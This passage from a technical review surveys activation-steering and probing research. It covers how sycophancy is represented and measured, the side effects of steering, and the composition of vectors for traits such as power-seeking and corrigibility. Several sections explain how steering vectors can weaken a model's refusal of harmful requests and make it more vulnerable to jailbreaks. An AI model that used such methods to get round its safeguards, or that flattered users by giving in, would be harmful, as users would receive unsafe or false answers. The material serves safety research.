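The researchers also checked whether the behaviours depend on shared directions. For each behaviour, they stacked the vectors from all the datasets, found perpendicular directions U that span them, and removed those directions from the activations:

h̃ = h − UUᵀh

Removing a behaviour's own directions reduced the AUROC for detecting it to about chance (0.44 to 0.55 for sycophantic agreement). Removing another behaviour's directions reduced it little in later layers. In early layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement also weakened the detection of sycophantic agreement, as expected if the model represents only general agreement there. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours.

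This confirms that the directions are distinct, but it doesn't show whether the model has two separate mechanisms or one agreement direction, a, combined with a truth direction, t. In the second case, sycophantic agreement would be a − t and honest agreement would be a + t. If a and t have equal lengths, these two combinations are perpendicular, so removing either would leave the other intact, and the model could produce the same result without separate mechanisms.

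### Dual-stance evaluation

A standard sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees less often with users' opinions after steering. A vector that made the model disagree with everything would pass this test. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) therefore presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better pets and that dogs are better pets is probably deferring to the user. On topics such as the shape of the Earth, the model should still agree with the correct side after steering.

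The prompt asked the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation and answer yes or no. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations just before disagreeing and agreeing replies. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%, from an initial rate of 93%. On five correct facts with a similar initial rate, it cut agreement by 14%, or by 20% when a sixth fact with lower initial agreement was included.

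Steering at half strength reduced agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 97% under the casual prompt, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral one. Sycophantic agreement was only 5% under the neutral prompt, so steering there removed very little sycophancy while greatly reducing accuracy.

Buchan argues that the vector doesn't push all replies equally towards disagreement, because agreement with opinions fell much further than agreement with facts, from similar starting rates. However, rates near 100% don't show how strongly the model prefers an answer. It might say "yes" nearly every time both to an opinion about cats and to the claim that the Earth is round, but prefer "yes" far more strongly for the claim about the Earth. An equal push could then reverse its answer about cats and barely change its answer about the Earth.

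Buchan also reports that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct subspaces, although the steering vector overlaps equally with both. The evidence for distinct subspaces is weak. The activations come from just before the reply, where repeated trials of one prompt should be almost identical, and the factual group has only six different prompts. The two halves of a random split of the data looked more alike than the two groups did, but both halves contained copies of the same prompts. The difference between the groups could come from their prompts' topics, such as pets and vaccines.

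Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result with Qwen3-32B in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They used a sycophancy vector, which they built from paired answers, and ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. With the sycophancy, Skeptic or Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones.

This test was small and used a different measure from Buchan's. If steering spoiled 14% of replies to true claims, as in Buchan's experiment, all eight replies would still be correct about 30% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right fact, whereas Buchan counted whether the model agreed. If a model said "I must respectfully disagree" and then restated the user's correct claim, Kelkar and colleagues would count the reply as correct, but Buchan would not count it as agreement.

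### A search for the direction of giving in

A developer might want to detect sycophancy before the model writes its reply. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a signal that a model was about to abandon a correct answer. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged each answer in one of four ways, and recorded the activation just before the second reply. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases.

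For each question, the researchers compared the challenges that changed the model's answer with those that didn't, so the question's topic couldn't explain the difference. They tested each direction on questions not used to build it and compared it with directions built from shuffled labels. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70.

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
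|---|---|---|
| Giving in, questions left out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Level needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Whether the user had challenged the answer | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Testing the direction on the same examples used to build it overstated how well it worked. In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, the AUROC was 0.81 on those examples but about 0.53 on new questions. With roughly 30 dimensions per example, the direction had fitted quirks of its training data.

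The perfect scores in the last row show that the method can find a strong signal. But a challenge adds a whole message to the prompt, so this control doesn't show that the method could find a subtle one.

Models also differ in what makes them give in and how often they do. Asking "Are you sure?" changed more of Qwen's answers than an emotional appeal did, but the emotional appeal changed more of Llama's. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without an argument changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's known answers but only 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's.

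Researchers also use different rules to label mixed replies. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" mentions the correct answer, Mars, but abandons it, so a search for "Mars" would count the reply as correct. In Aamir and Bin Adil's data, such searches underestimated the rate of giving in by 18 to 24 percentage points. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) usually count "You are right" followed by a correction as sycophantic, but allow polite phrases before a clear correction. Probes trained on labels from different rules may therefore learn different mixtures of politeness and agreement.

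### Do these results conflict?

The three main studies asked different questions, and their results can all be true.

| Study | Models steered or probed | What the vector contrasts | Activation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Agreement with false claims and all other replies | End of the reply |
| Buchan | 8 billion | Disagreement and agreement | Before the reply |
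| Aamir and Bin Adil | 1 to 1.5 billion | Giving in and holding firm | Before the reply |

Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement among the negative examples for their sycophancy vector, so the vector can separate sycophancy from genuine agreement. Buchan's vector contrasts agreement with disagreement, so there is no clear reason to expect it to leave agreement with true claims intact. In the earlier notation, Buchan's vector would point roughly along −a, while subtracting the sycophancy vector also adds t. Buchan's result is therefore a reason for caution about a common way of building vectors, but it isn't evidence that a selective vector can't exist. Testing the vectors of Vennemeyer and colleagues on Buchan's items would compare the two approaches directly.

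The null result is for predicting sycophancy before the reply, when the outcome may not be settled yet. Activations at the end of a reply can contain information about the text just generated. Model size may matter too, but *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found a usable signal in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by reading activations at the ends of sentences in its reasoning. For the most strongly sycophantic sentences, the probe was 3.1 points more accurate than a classifier that used only the text.

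The signal may also be easier to find in individual attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). Aamir and Bin Adil cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), in which steering worked through a small set of heads but poorly through the residual stream. Buchan suggests that combining many heads' outputs may dilute the difference between sycophantic and factual agreement.

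### Warmth, ingratiation and conflict avoidance

Sycophantic agreement may consist of several behaviours. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) defined three modes from combinations of personality traits: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, using a system prompt to give it either a persona matching one of the modes or a neutral persona.

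Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards. In a test that added an anti-sycophancy persona, a language model given only the replies identified the correct persona 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. It identified the conflict-avoiding persona only 18.7% of the time and usually labelled it as the warm one.

The comparison favours the probes, because they read activations from the end of a prompt that contained the persona description, while the judge had only the reply. Each mode had one fixed description, so a probe could succeed by detecting that description.

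To check for this, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without personas, where the pressure came from the situation: a vulnerable person wanting reassurance, a chance of promotion, or a hostile colleague. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But these scenarios also differ in content, so a probe could separate the modes just by distinguishing a hostile colleague from a vulnerable person.

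Transfer from personas to situations is a harder test. Without adjustment, probes trained on the persona prompts were 45% accurate at layer 22, compared with 33% by chance. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, or 49 of 60 scenarios, after the researchers standardised each dataset using its own averages and spreads. Layer 22 was the best of six layers, and the others reached 45% to 65%. The adjustment needs a batch of examples from the new setting, which a monitor scoring its first conversation wouldn't have.

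All three modes shift activations in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.63 and 0.87, so a single sycophancy vector would probably affect all of them, though perhaps unequally. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether steering could turn one mode into another. In *Beacon* (2025), steering against sycophancy left eleven errors. Only two involved emotional framing, while hedged agreement became more prominent. This is consistent with steering working better on some forms than others, but eleven errors are too few to establish it.

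### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Training can move two measures of sycophancy in opposite directions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Tülu 3 at several stages of training. Between fine-tuning on example replies and the final version, its rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 50.9% to 45.7%, while its rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 93.5%.

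Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for a corresponding difference inside two models. In their conversations, the assistant either corrects a false claim (factual) or gives a neutral view (opinion), and the user objects. They count the model's next reply as sycophantic if it accepts the user's position. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one type of conversation and tested on each type, and of a classifier that used only the words of the reply.

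| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual, words only | Factual | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Opinion, words only | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The steering vectors for opinion and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, the two vectors had similar effects on both types of sycophancy. In Llama, opinion sycophancy varied by 59 percentage points when steered with its own vector, and it still varied by 19 points with the factual vector, despite the low cosine similarity.

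Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two types in nearly the same way and Llama represents them more separately. Wording could explain part of Gemma's result, since a words-only classifier did almost as well as the probes. If Gemma gives in with phrases like "You are absolutely right" in both types of conversation, a probe that detects those phrases will transfer from one type to the other. Training the words-only classifier on one type and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer wording could explain.

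The researchers also steered Llama with both vectors at once, each with its own strength. The lowest rates they reached without too many unclear replies were 9% for factual sycophancy and 7% for opinion sycophancy. A single vector built from both types reached 11% and 14%. Part of the improvement from using two vectors may come from the search, because two strengths give many more combinations to try than one.

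## Does steering one concept change others?

In the sycophancy experiments, steering one behaviour barely changed the other two. But the experiments measured only those three behaviours, so the vectors could still change others. A more complete test needs text in which researchers know which concepts are present, and the easiest way to get it is to generate artificial sentences.

### Steering tone, topic and grammar

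In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated about 382,000 sentences from a fixed grammar. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could control how often two labels occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

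They compared probes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Training keeps most features at zero for any one input, in the hope that each feature will represent a single concept. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels.

Probes identified the concepts better than autoencoders did at training correlations up to 0.9. The probes' accuracy held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. If two concepts each occur in half of the examples, a correlation of 0.5 means that the second appears in 75% of examples with the first and 25% of those without it. The earlier example of 90% and 10% corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, where the probes were less accurate.

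The autoencoder features also looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although fully recovering a concept generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering a feature to affect only its own concept.

To test this, they found the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest value on the training data. A probe at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) They summarised the changes with two scores:

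selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in other concepts

independence = change in the target / sum of the changes in the target when steering other concepts' features

The sums use the absolute value of each change. They leave out other values of the target's own concept, because making a sentence more positive necessarily makes it less negative. The table shows the average scores for three types of autoencoder. The "difference" type learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

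| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

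Every average selectivity is below 1, so the off-target changes together usually exceeded the change in the target. The off-target changes are summed over seven to nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.3 means a typical off-target change was about 40% as large as the intended one. Selectivity was much higher than average for some concepts, reaching 1.29.

Confounding in the training data doesn't explain these side effects. They were already large at a correlation of 0.1, and raising the correlation to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons.

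The choice of feature may explain some of them. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. A feature chosen because it correlates with past tense may therefore work poorly for producing past tense.

### Additive effects can still spill over

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. They predicted the joint change in a concept's log-odds by adding the changes from steering each feature separately. The predictions closely matched the actual changes (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), even when the concepts were highly correlated in training.

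Part of this additivity comes from the method. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, so changing two features together changes the activation by exactly the sum of their separate effects. Only the later layers can create an interaction. Small interactions can also exist when R² is near 1, because the wide range of steering strengths makes the total variance large and the interactions account for little of it.

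Steering can be additive without being selective. Let S_ij be the change in concept j's log-odds when a developer steers concept i. Steering is selective if S_ij is close to zero whenever i and j are different concepts. It is additive if steering concepts 1 and 2 together changes concept j's log-odds by S_1j + S_2j, even if the side effects are large.

For example, suppose a developer uses one vector to reduce flattery and another to reduce known falsehoods, and each also lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by 0.8. If the model originally refuses 90% of such requests, it will refuse about 80% with either vector and 65% with both. The interaction contrast is zero on the log-odds scale, but two tolerable side effects add up to a serious one. If one vector had instead raised the log-odds by 0.8, the side effects would have cancelled.

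These results come from grammatical and topical concepts in narrow, artificial text. The models are small, and the steering vectors are autoencoder features, whereas most safety studies use a difference of means. The experiment measured effects with a probe at the final layer, so it doesn't show how much the generated text would have changed.

### Side effects across safety behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader set of behaviours in larger models, although it can't control which concepts occur together. It uses five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to steer five behaviours separately: refusal, two forms of bias and two forms of hallucination. After each intervention, it also measures the behaviours that weren't steered, including the broader areas of social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. The tests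 draw on 18 datasets.

They summarise the side effects of an intervention as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over the off-target datasets)

Entanglement counts improvements as much as declines. Because it is an average, it can also be small when one behaviour changes a lot. If one of 16 scores moves by 40 percentage points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 10 points. Siu and colleagues therefore also report each change separately.

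Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Steering that suppressed refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views up to 25% to the right in one case and up to 28% to the left in another. Reasoning was comparatively stable. These figures are the largest changes among many combinations of model, method and behaviour, not typical ones.

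Side effects also depended on how the researchers built the vector. In Llama, vectors built with two different methods targeted claims with no basis in the prompt or the training data. One also reduced contradictions between the reply and the text supplied in the prompt, while the other increased them. A developer therefore can't assume that the side effects reported for one vector meant to reduce hallucination will apply to a new one.

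Some side effects were beneficial. In Llama and Qwen, one method of suppressing refusal made the models less likely to subtly change the meaning of a user's opinion when rephrasing it.

By default, the researchers discarded interventions that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Side effects remained even with the filter, so a check on ordinary instructions misses many changes in safety behaviour.

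Stronger steering generally has larger side effects, so two vectors are hard to compare unless they change the target by similar amounts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring how clearly each reply expressed a target concept and how much other abilities declined. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. When the researchers steered in languages other than English, the intended effect often persisted, but replies became less fluent and less relevant.

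### How an unrelated vector can weaken refusal

Refusal is particularly important to check, because a developer may weaken it while trying to change something else. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each gave an unsafe reply to a harmful request.

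Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the rate of unsafe replies by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Changes were typically below 15 points for plain harmful requests and much larger for jailbreak prompts. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusal, perhaps because both can make a model more compliant. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems strengthened refusal.

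The proposed explanation is geometric. Let r be a refusal direction of length 1, built from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Any steering vector v can be split into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it:

v = (v·r)r + v⊥

If v·r is negative, adding v moves the activation away from refusal, even if v targets an unrelated concept. For example, if v has a cosine of −0.3 with r, adding it moves the activation away from refusal by 30% of v's length.

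In five of the six models, a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in its effect on the rate of unsafe replies. In the smallest model, it explained only 2%. These figures come from one type of jailbreak, chosen because it showed the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

Whether a steering vector points towards or away from refusal also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, made three Qwen models less likely to refuse them. A vector that points towards refusal made false refusals much more common. The sycophancy vector also points away from refusal, so subtracting it should cause more refusals, including some unnecessary ones.

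Li and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the part of each steering vector that lies along r and steering with the remainder, v⊥. A vector with a cosine of −0.3 with r keeps 95% of its length after this removal. In the five larger models, the average change in unsafe replies shrank by only about 15% to 25%, which suggests that overlap with r is only part of the cause.

Overlap with r predicts the differences between vectors well, yet removing it has little effect. One possible explanation is that several directions control refusal and that a vector's overlaps with them tend to rise and fall together. The overlap with r would then predict the others well, but removing it would leave them in place. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

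Steering can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests in ways that ordinary checks don't detect. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steering appeared selective because the models kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests, but it made them substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Separating the harmful component

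Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, offer a repair. Instead of removing a known refusal direction, they search for the direction whose removal best restores refusal. The repaired vector is

v* = v − (v·q)q

where q is a learned direction of length 1. The search rewards refusal of harmful requests under two constraints: the steered model's replies must stay close to those the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. If a candidate violates a constraint, the search gives that constraint more weight.

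The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, averaged over the three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
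| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The repair also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that the researchers hadn't used in the search. The repaired vectors' intended effect averaged 105% of the original in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B.

Steering still raised the rate of unsafe replies by up to 4.6 percentage points across the strengths and types of request tested. In Llama, the worst combination of strength and request type produced 8.3% unsafe replies, compared with 4.7% for the unsteered model. In Qwen2.5-14B, positive steering kept only about 75% of its intended effect. False refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions, but rose up to 3.2 points above the unsteered rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

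Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful component can be separated from the useful one, but their tests suggest that the separation depends on the constraints. Without the limit on false refusals, Llama's false refusal rate rose by 13 points with the corrigibility vector. Without either constraint, it rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. Removing two directions instead of one from the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B improved safety a little further but cut the intended effect by more than half.

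Steering in opposite directions sometimes changed refusal in the same way. The original vectors tended to weaken Llama's refusals at both positive and negative strengths, and the repaired vectors strengthened Qwen2.5-7B's refusals against most jailbreaks at both. If the effect were purely linear, with a vector only pushing along fixed directions, reversing the sign of the steering strength would reverse it. Overlap with a refusal direction therefore can't be the full explanation, though it may be a good approximation for small changes.

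The repair targets only refusal. A repaired vector could still shift the social or political behaviours that Siu and colleagues measured, and the search for q could introduce new shifts in those behaviours.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Predicting where these side effects will occur would let developers test for more of them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every reply for all 67. They kept 47 to 52 steering vectors per model that reliably changed their intended behaviour.

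Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, which changed many scores together, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variance.

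Steering one concept often affected a second concept differently from how steering the second affected the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%.

The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict asymmetric side effects, because it is the same whichever vector the developer uses. Measures of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. In checks on Gemma-3-4B, a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction also failed to predict changes in refusal, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.24.

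This appears to conflict with the strong relationship Li and colleagues found, but the tests differed. Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, whereas Li and colleagues got their strongest results with a jailbreak. Model size may matter too, since the only model in which Li and colleagues found no relationship was their smallest. Until someone runs both tests on the same models and vectors, a low cosine with the refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

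Ong and colleagues got better predictions by treating the vector that changes one behaviour and the probe that detects another as different things. They trained a probe r_j for each behaviour at a later layer, and a matrix W that predicts the activation at that layer from the activation at the steering layer. Both use only text from the unsteered model. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

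(Wv_i)·r_j

Swapping i and j changes this formula, so it can predict opposite signs for the effect of i on j and the effect of j on i. Among the tenth of side effects with the largest predicted size, its predicted direction was correct for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its rankings of side effects were only moderately accurate, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Replacing the predicted activation change with the real one improved the predictions only modestly, which suggests that the probes cause most of the remaining error.

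The method is therefore better suited to choosing which behaviours to test than to replacing the tests. The scores it uses also depend on the judge model, and the judge's rankings met the researchers' criterion for agreement with a human rater's on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

### Why adding a probe to an activation is questionable

A developer can steer a model by adding a probe's weight vector w to the activation h. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that this combines two different kinds of object. An activation is a point in the model's representation space, while a probe is a rule for turning such a point into a number.

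Adding a probe's weight vector w to the activations steers in a direction that depends on the units of the activations, even when the model and the concept stay the same. Suppose the first entry of every activation were recorded on a scale that made it ten times larger. The probe's first weight would have to be ten times smaller to give the same score. Adding w would then move the first entry by a tenth of the original amount. Since the entry itself would be ten times larger, the relative change would be 100 times smaller. A difference of means avoids this problem because it would be rescaled along with the activations.

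Park and colleagues propose a method called dual steering for the model's final layer. There, each possible next token y has its own vector γ_y, and the model gives it the probability

P(y) = exp(h·γ_y) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Each activation therefore has a second description, the average token vector weighted by these probabilities:

φ(h) = Σ P(y)γ_y

This average is the same kind of object as w, because both give a number when multiplied by an activation. Dual steering adds w to it and then finds the activation h′ that matches the result:

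φ(h′) = φ(h) + αw

This rule follows from changing the model's output probabilities as little as possible while reaching a probe score of w·h′ = c. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P_h to P_h′, whose gradient with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the minimum under the constraint, this gradient must be a multiple of w, which gives the rule.

Suppose, for example, that a model is completing "He is my" and can choose only "father", "mother" or "friend". Let their vectors be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that w = (2, 0) is a perfect probe for "mother" against "father". Starting from h = (−2, 0), the two methods give these probabilities when "father" and "mother" become equally likely:

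| | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Adding w to h | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dual steering | 44.1% | 44.1% | 11.7% |

Adding w makes "friend" almost three times as likely, although friendship is unrelated to the concept. Dual steering keeps the probability of "friend" fixed by also lowering the second entry of h from 0 to about −1.3.

Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, dual steering changes the off-target probabilities as little as possible for a given probe score. The probe must represent the concept accurately even for activations far from its training data, and every output token must either belong to a matched pair, such as "father" and "mother", or be unrelated to the concept.

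In practice, the method takes many small steps. Each step Δh solves

Cov(γ)Δh = εw

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities and ε sets the size of the step. When the model is nearly certain of one token, this equation may have no usable solution, so the researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

The experiments tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb forms and English versus French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. They used two probes for each concept: the difference between average activations and the difference between average values of φ. With both probes, dual steering preserved off-target probabilities better overall than adding the probe vector did. Adding the difference between average activations sometimes worked well too, because it often left the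 total probability of the matched pairs almost unchanged. Even then, the ranking of off-target tokens could shift.

These experiments cover single-token predictions and image matching at the final layer, but developers usually steer at middle layers and care about whole replies. The argument also can't explain most of the refusal results above. Both Li and colleagues and Li and Kasneci built their vectors from differences between activations, the right kind of object to add, and those vectors still weakened refusal.

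## Can several steering vectors be added together?

A developer who wants a model to flatter less and state fewer known falsehoods could add together the steering vectors for the two behaviours. In the small models that Mueller and colleagues steered, the joint effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Tests of vectors for safety-related behaviours in chat models have given much more mixed results.

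### The first tests

In an early test, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (preferring a reward now to a larger one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and sycophancy about politics. Each behaviour had about 1,000 questions with two possible answers, and they used 500 of these to make its steering vector. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that changed this score most without breaking the model.

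They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, either summing or averaging the vectors, with or without weighting each by its own best strength, and either adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. No version had a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. Opposition to immigration generally moved the wrong way, falling when they added the merged vector and rising when they subtracted it. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

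Keeping the vectors separate looked more promising. The researchers added a different vector at each of layers 11 to 15, all at the same strength. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each vector was used alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less reliably. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points. Sycophancy didn't change, but its vector had almost no effect on its own either, so we can't tell from this result whether combining vectors works.

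The comparison favoured adding the vectors at separate layers. The researchers tried 81 strengths for the separate vectors, but only one for each merged version. Averaging five vectors also reduces each to a fifth of its strength. The myopia vector worked best at strength 2 when added at layer 15, but it entered the weighted average at 0.4 and the unweighted one at 0.2. Some of the merged vectors may have failed only because their strength was wrong. Low strength can't explain why the effect on immigration reversed, but off-target effects of the other four vectors could.

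Applying steering vectors at separate layers also adds them together. A vector added at layer 11 is still in the residual stream at layer 15 unless the output of the layers in between cancels it. To find out whether separating the vectors helps, a researcher would have to test the merged vector over the same range of strengths.

Three other papers from 2024 were more encouraging. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) trained its vectors by optimisation instead of averaging activations, then summed them in pairs on Llama 2 7B. One pair was power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and the other was hallucination and willingness to have the model's goals changed for the worse. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 4.

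| Behaviour | No steering | Own vector | Both vectors | Rise needed from the other vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 | 0.41 |
| Accepting worse goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 0.32 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 0.60 |

Every score was higher with both vectors than with the behaviour's own vector alone. However, the paper doesn't report how the other vector alone affects each behaviour. The last column shows how much that vector would have to raise the score if the effects were additive. For accepting worse goals, this is more than twice the rise from the behaviour's own vector (0.12), so either the hallucination vector has a large side effect on that behaviour or the two vectors interact.

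In a small side experiment, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) steered Phi-3 to follow two writing instructions at once, such as using only lowercase letters and avoiding a given word. With each vector at its own best layer, the model followed both instructions more often.

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered the language, safety and formality of Mistral 7B's replies. They found that the best strength depends on the property. Steering towards another language could be strong if it faded over the course of the reply, but even weak steering for formality made the text much less fluent. A single strength for all the vectors, as in the test with separate layers on Llama 2, is therefore unlikely to suit every one.

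### How long is the sum?

Even if two vectors each have a suitable strength, their sum may be too strong. For vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the length of the sum is

‖v_A + v_B‖ = √(2 + 2c)

The sum of two unit-length steering vectors, v_A and v_B, has length √(2 + 2c), where c is the cosine between them. This length is 1.41 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1.90 when their cosine is 0.8. Adding both vectors moves the activation by 1 + c along v_A, because v_B contributes c in that direction. At a cosine of 0.8, a developer who sets both strengths to 1 steers each concept at a strength of 1.8.

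Vectors can also partly cancel. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. The table includes both values, and its last column shows how strongly the sum pushes along each concept after a developer shrinks it back to length 1.

| Cosine | Length of the sum | Push along each concept | Push after rescaling |
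|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 0.95 |

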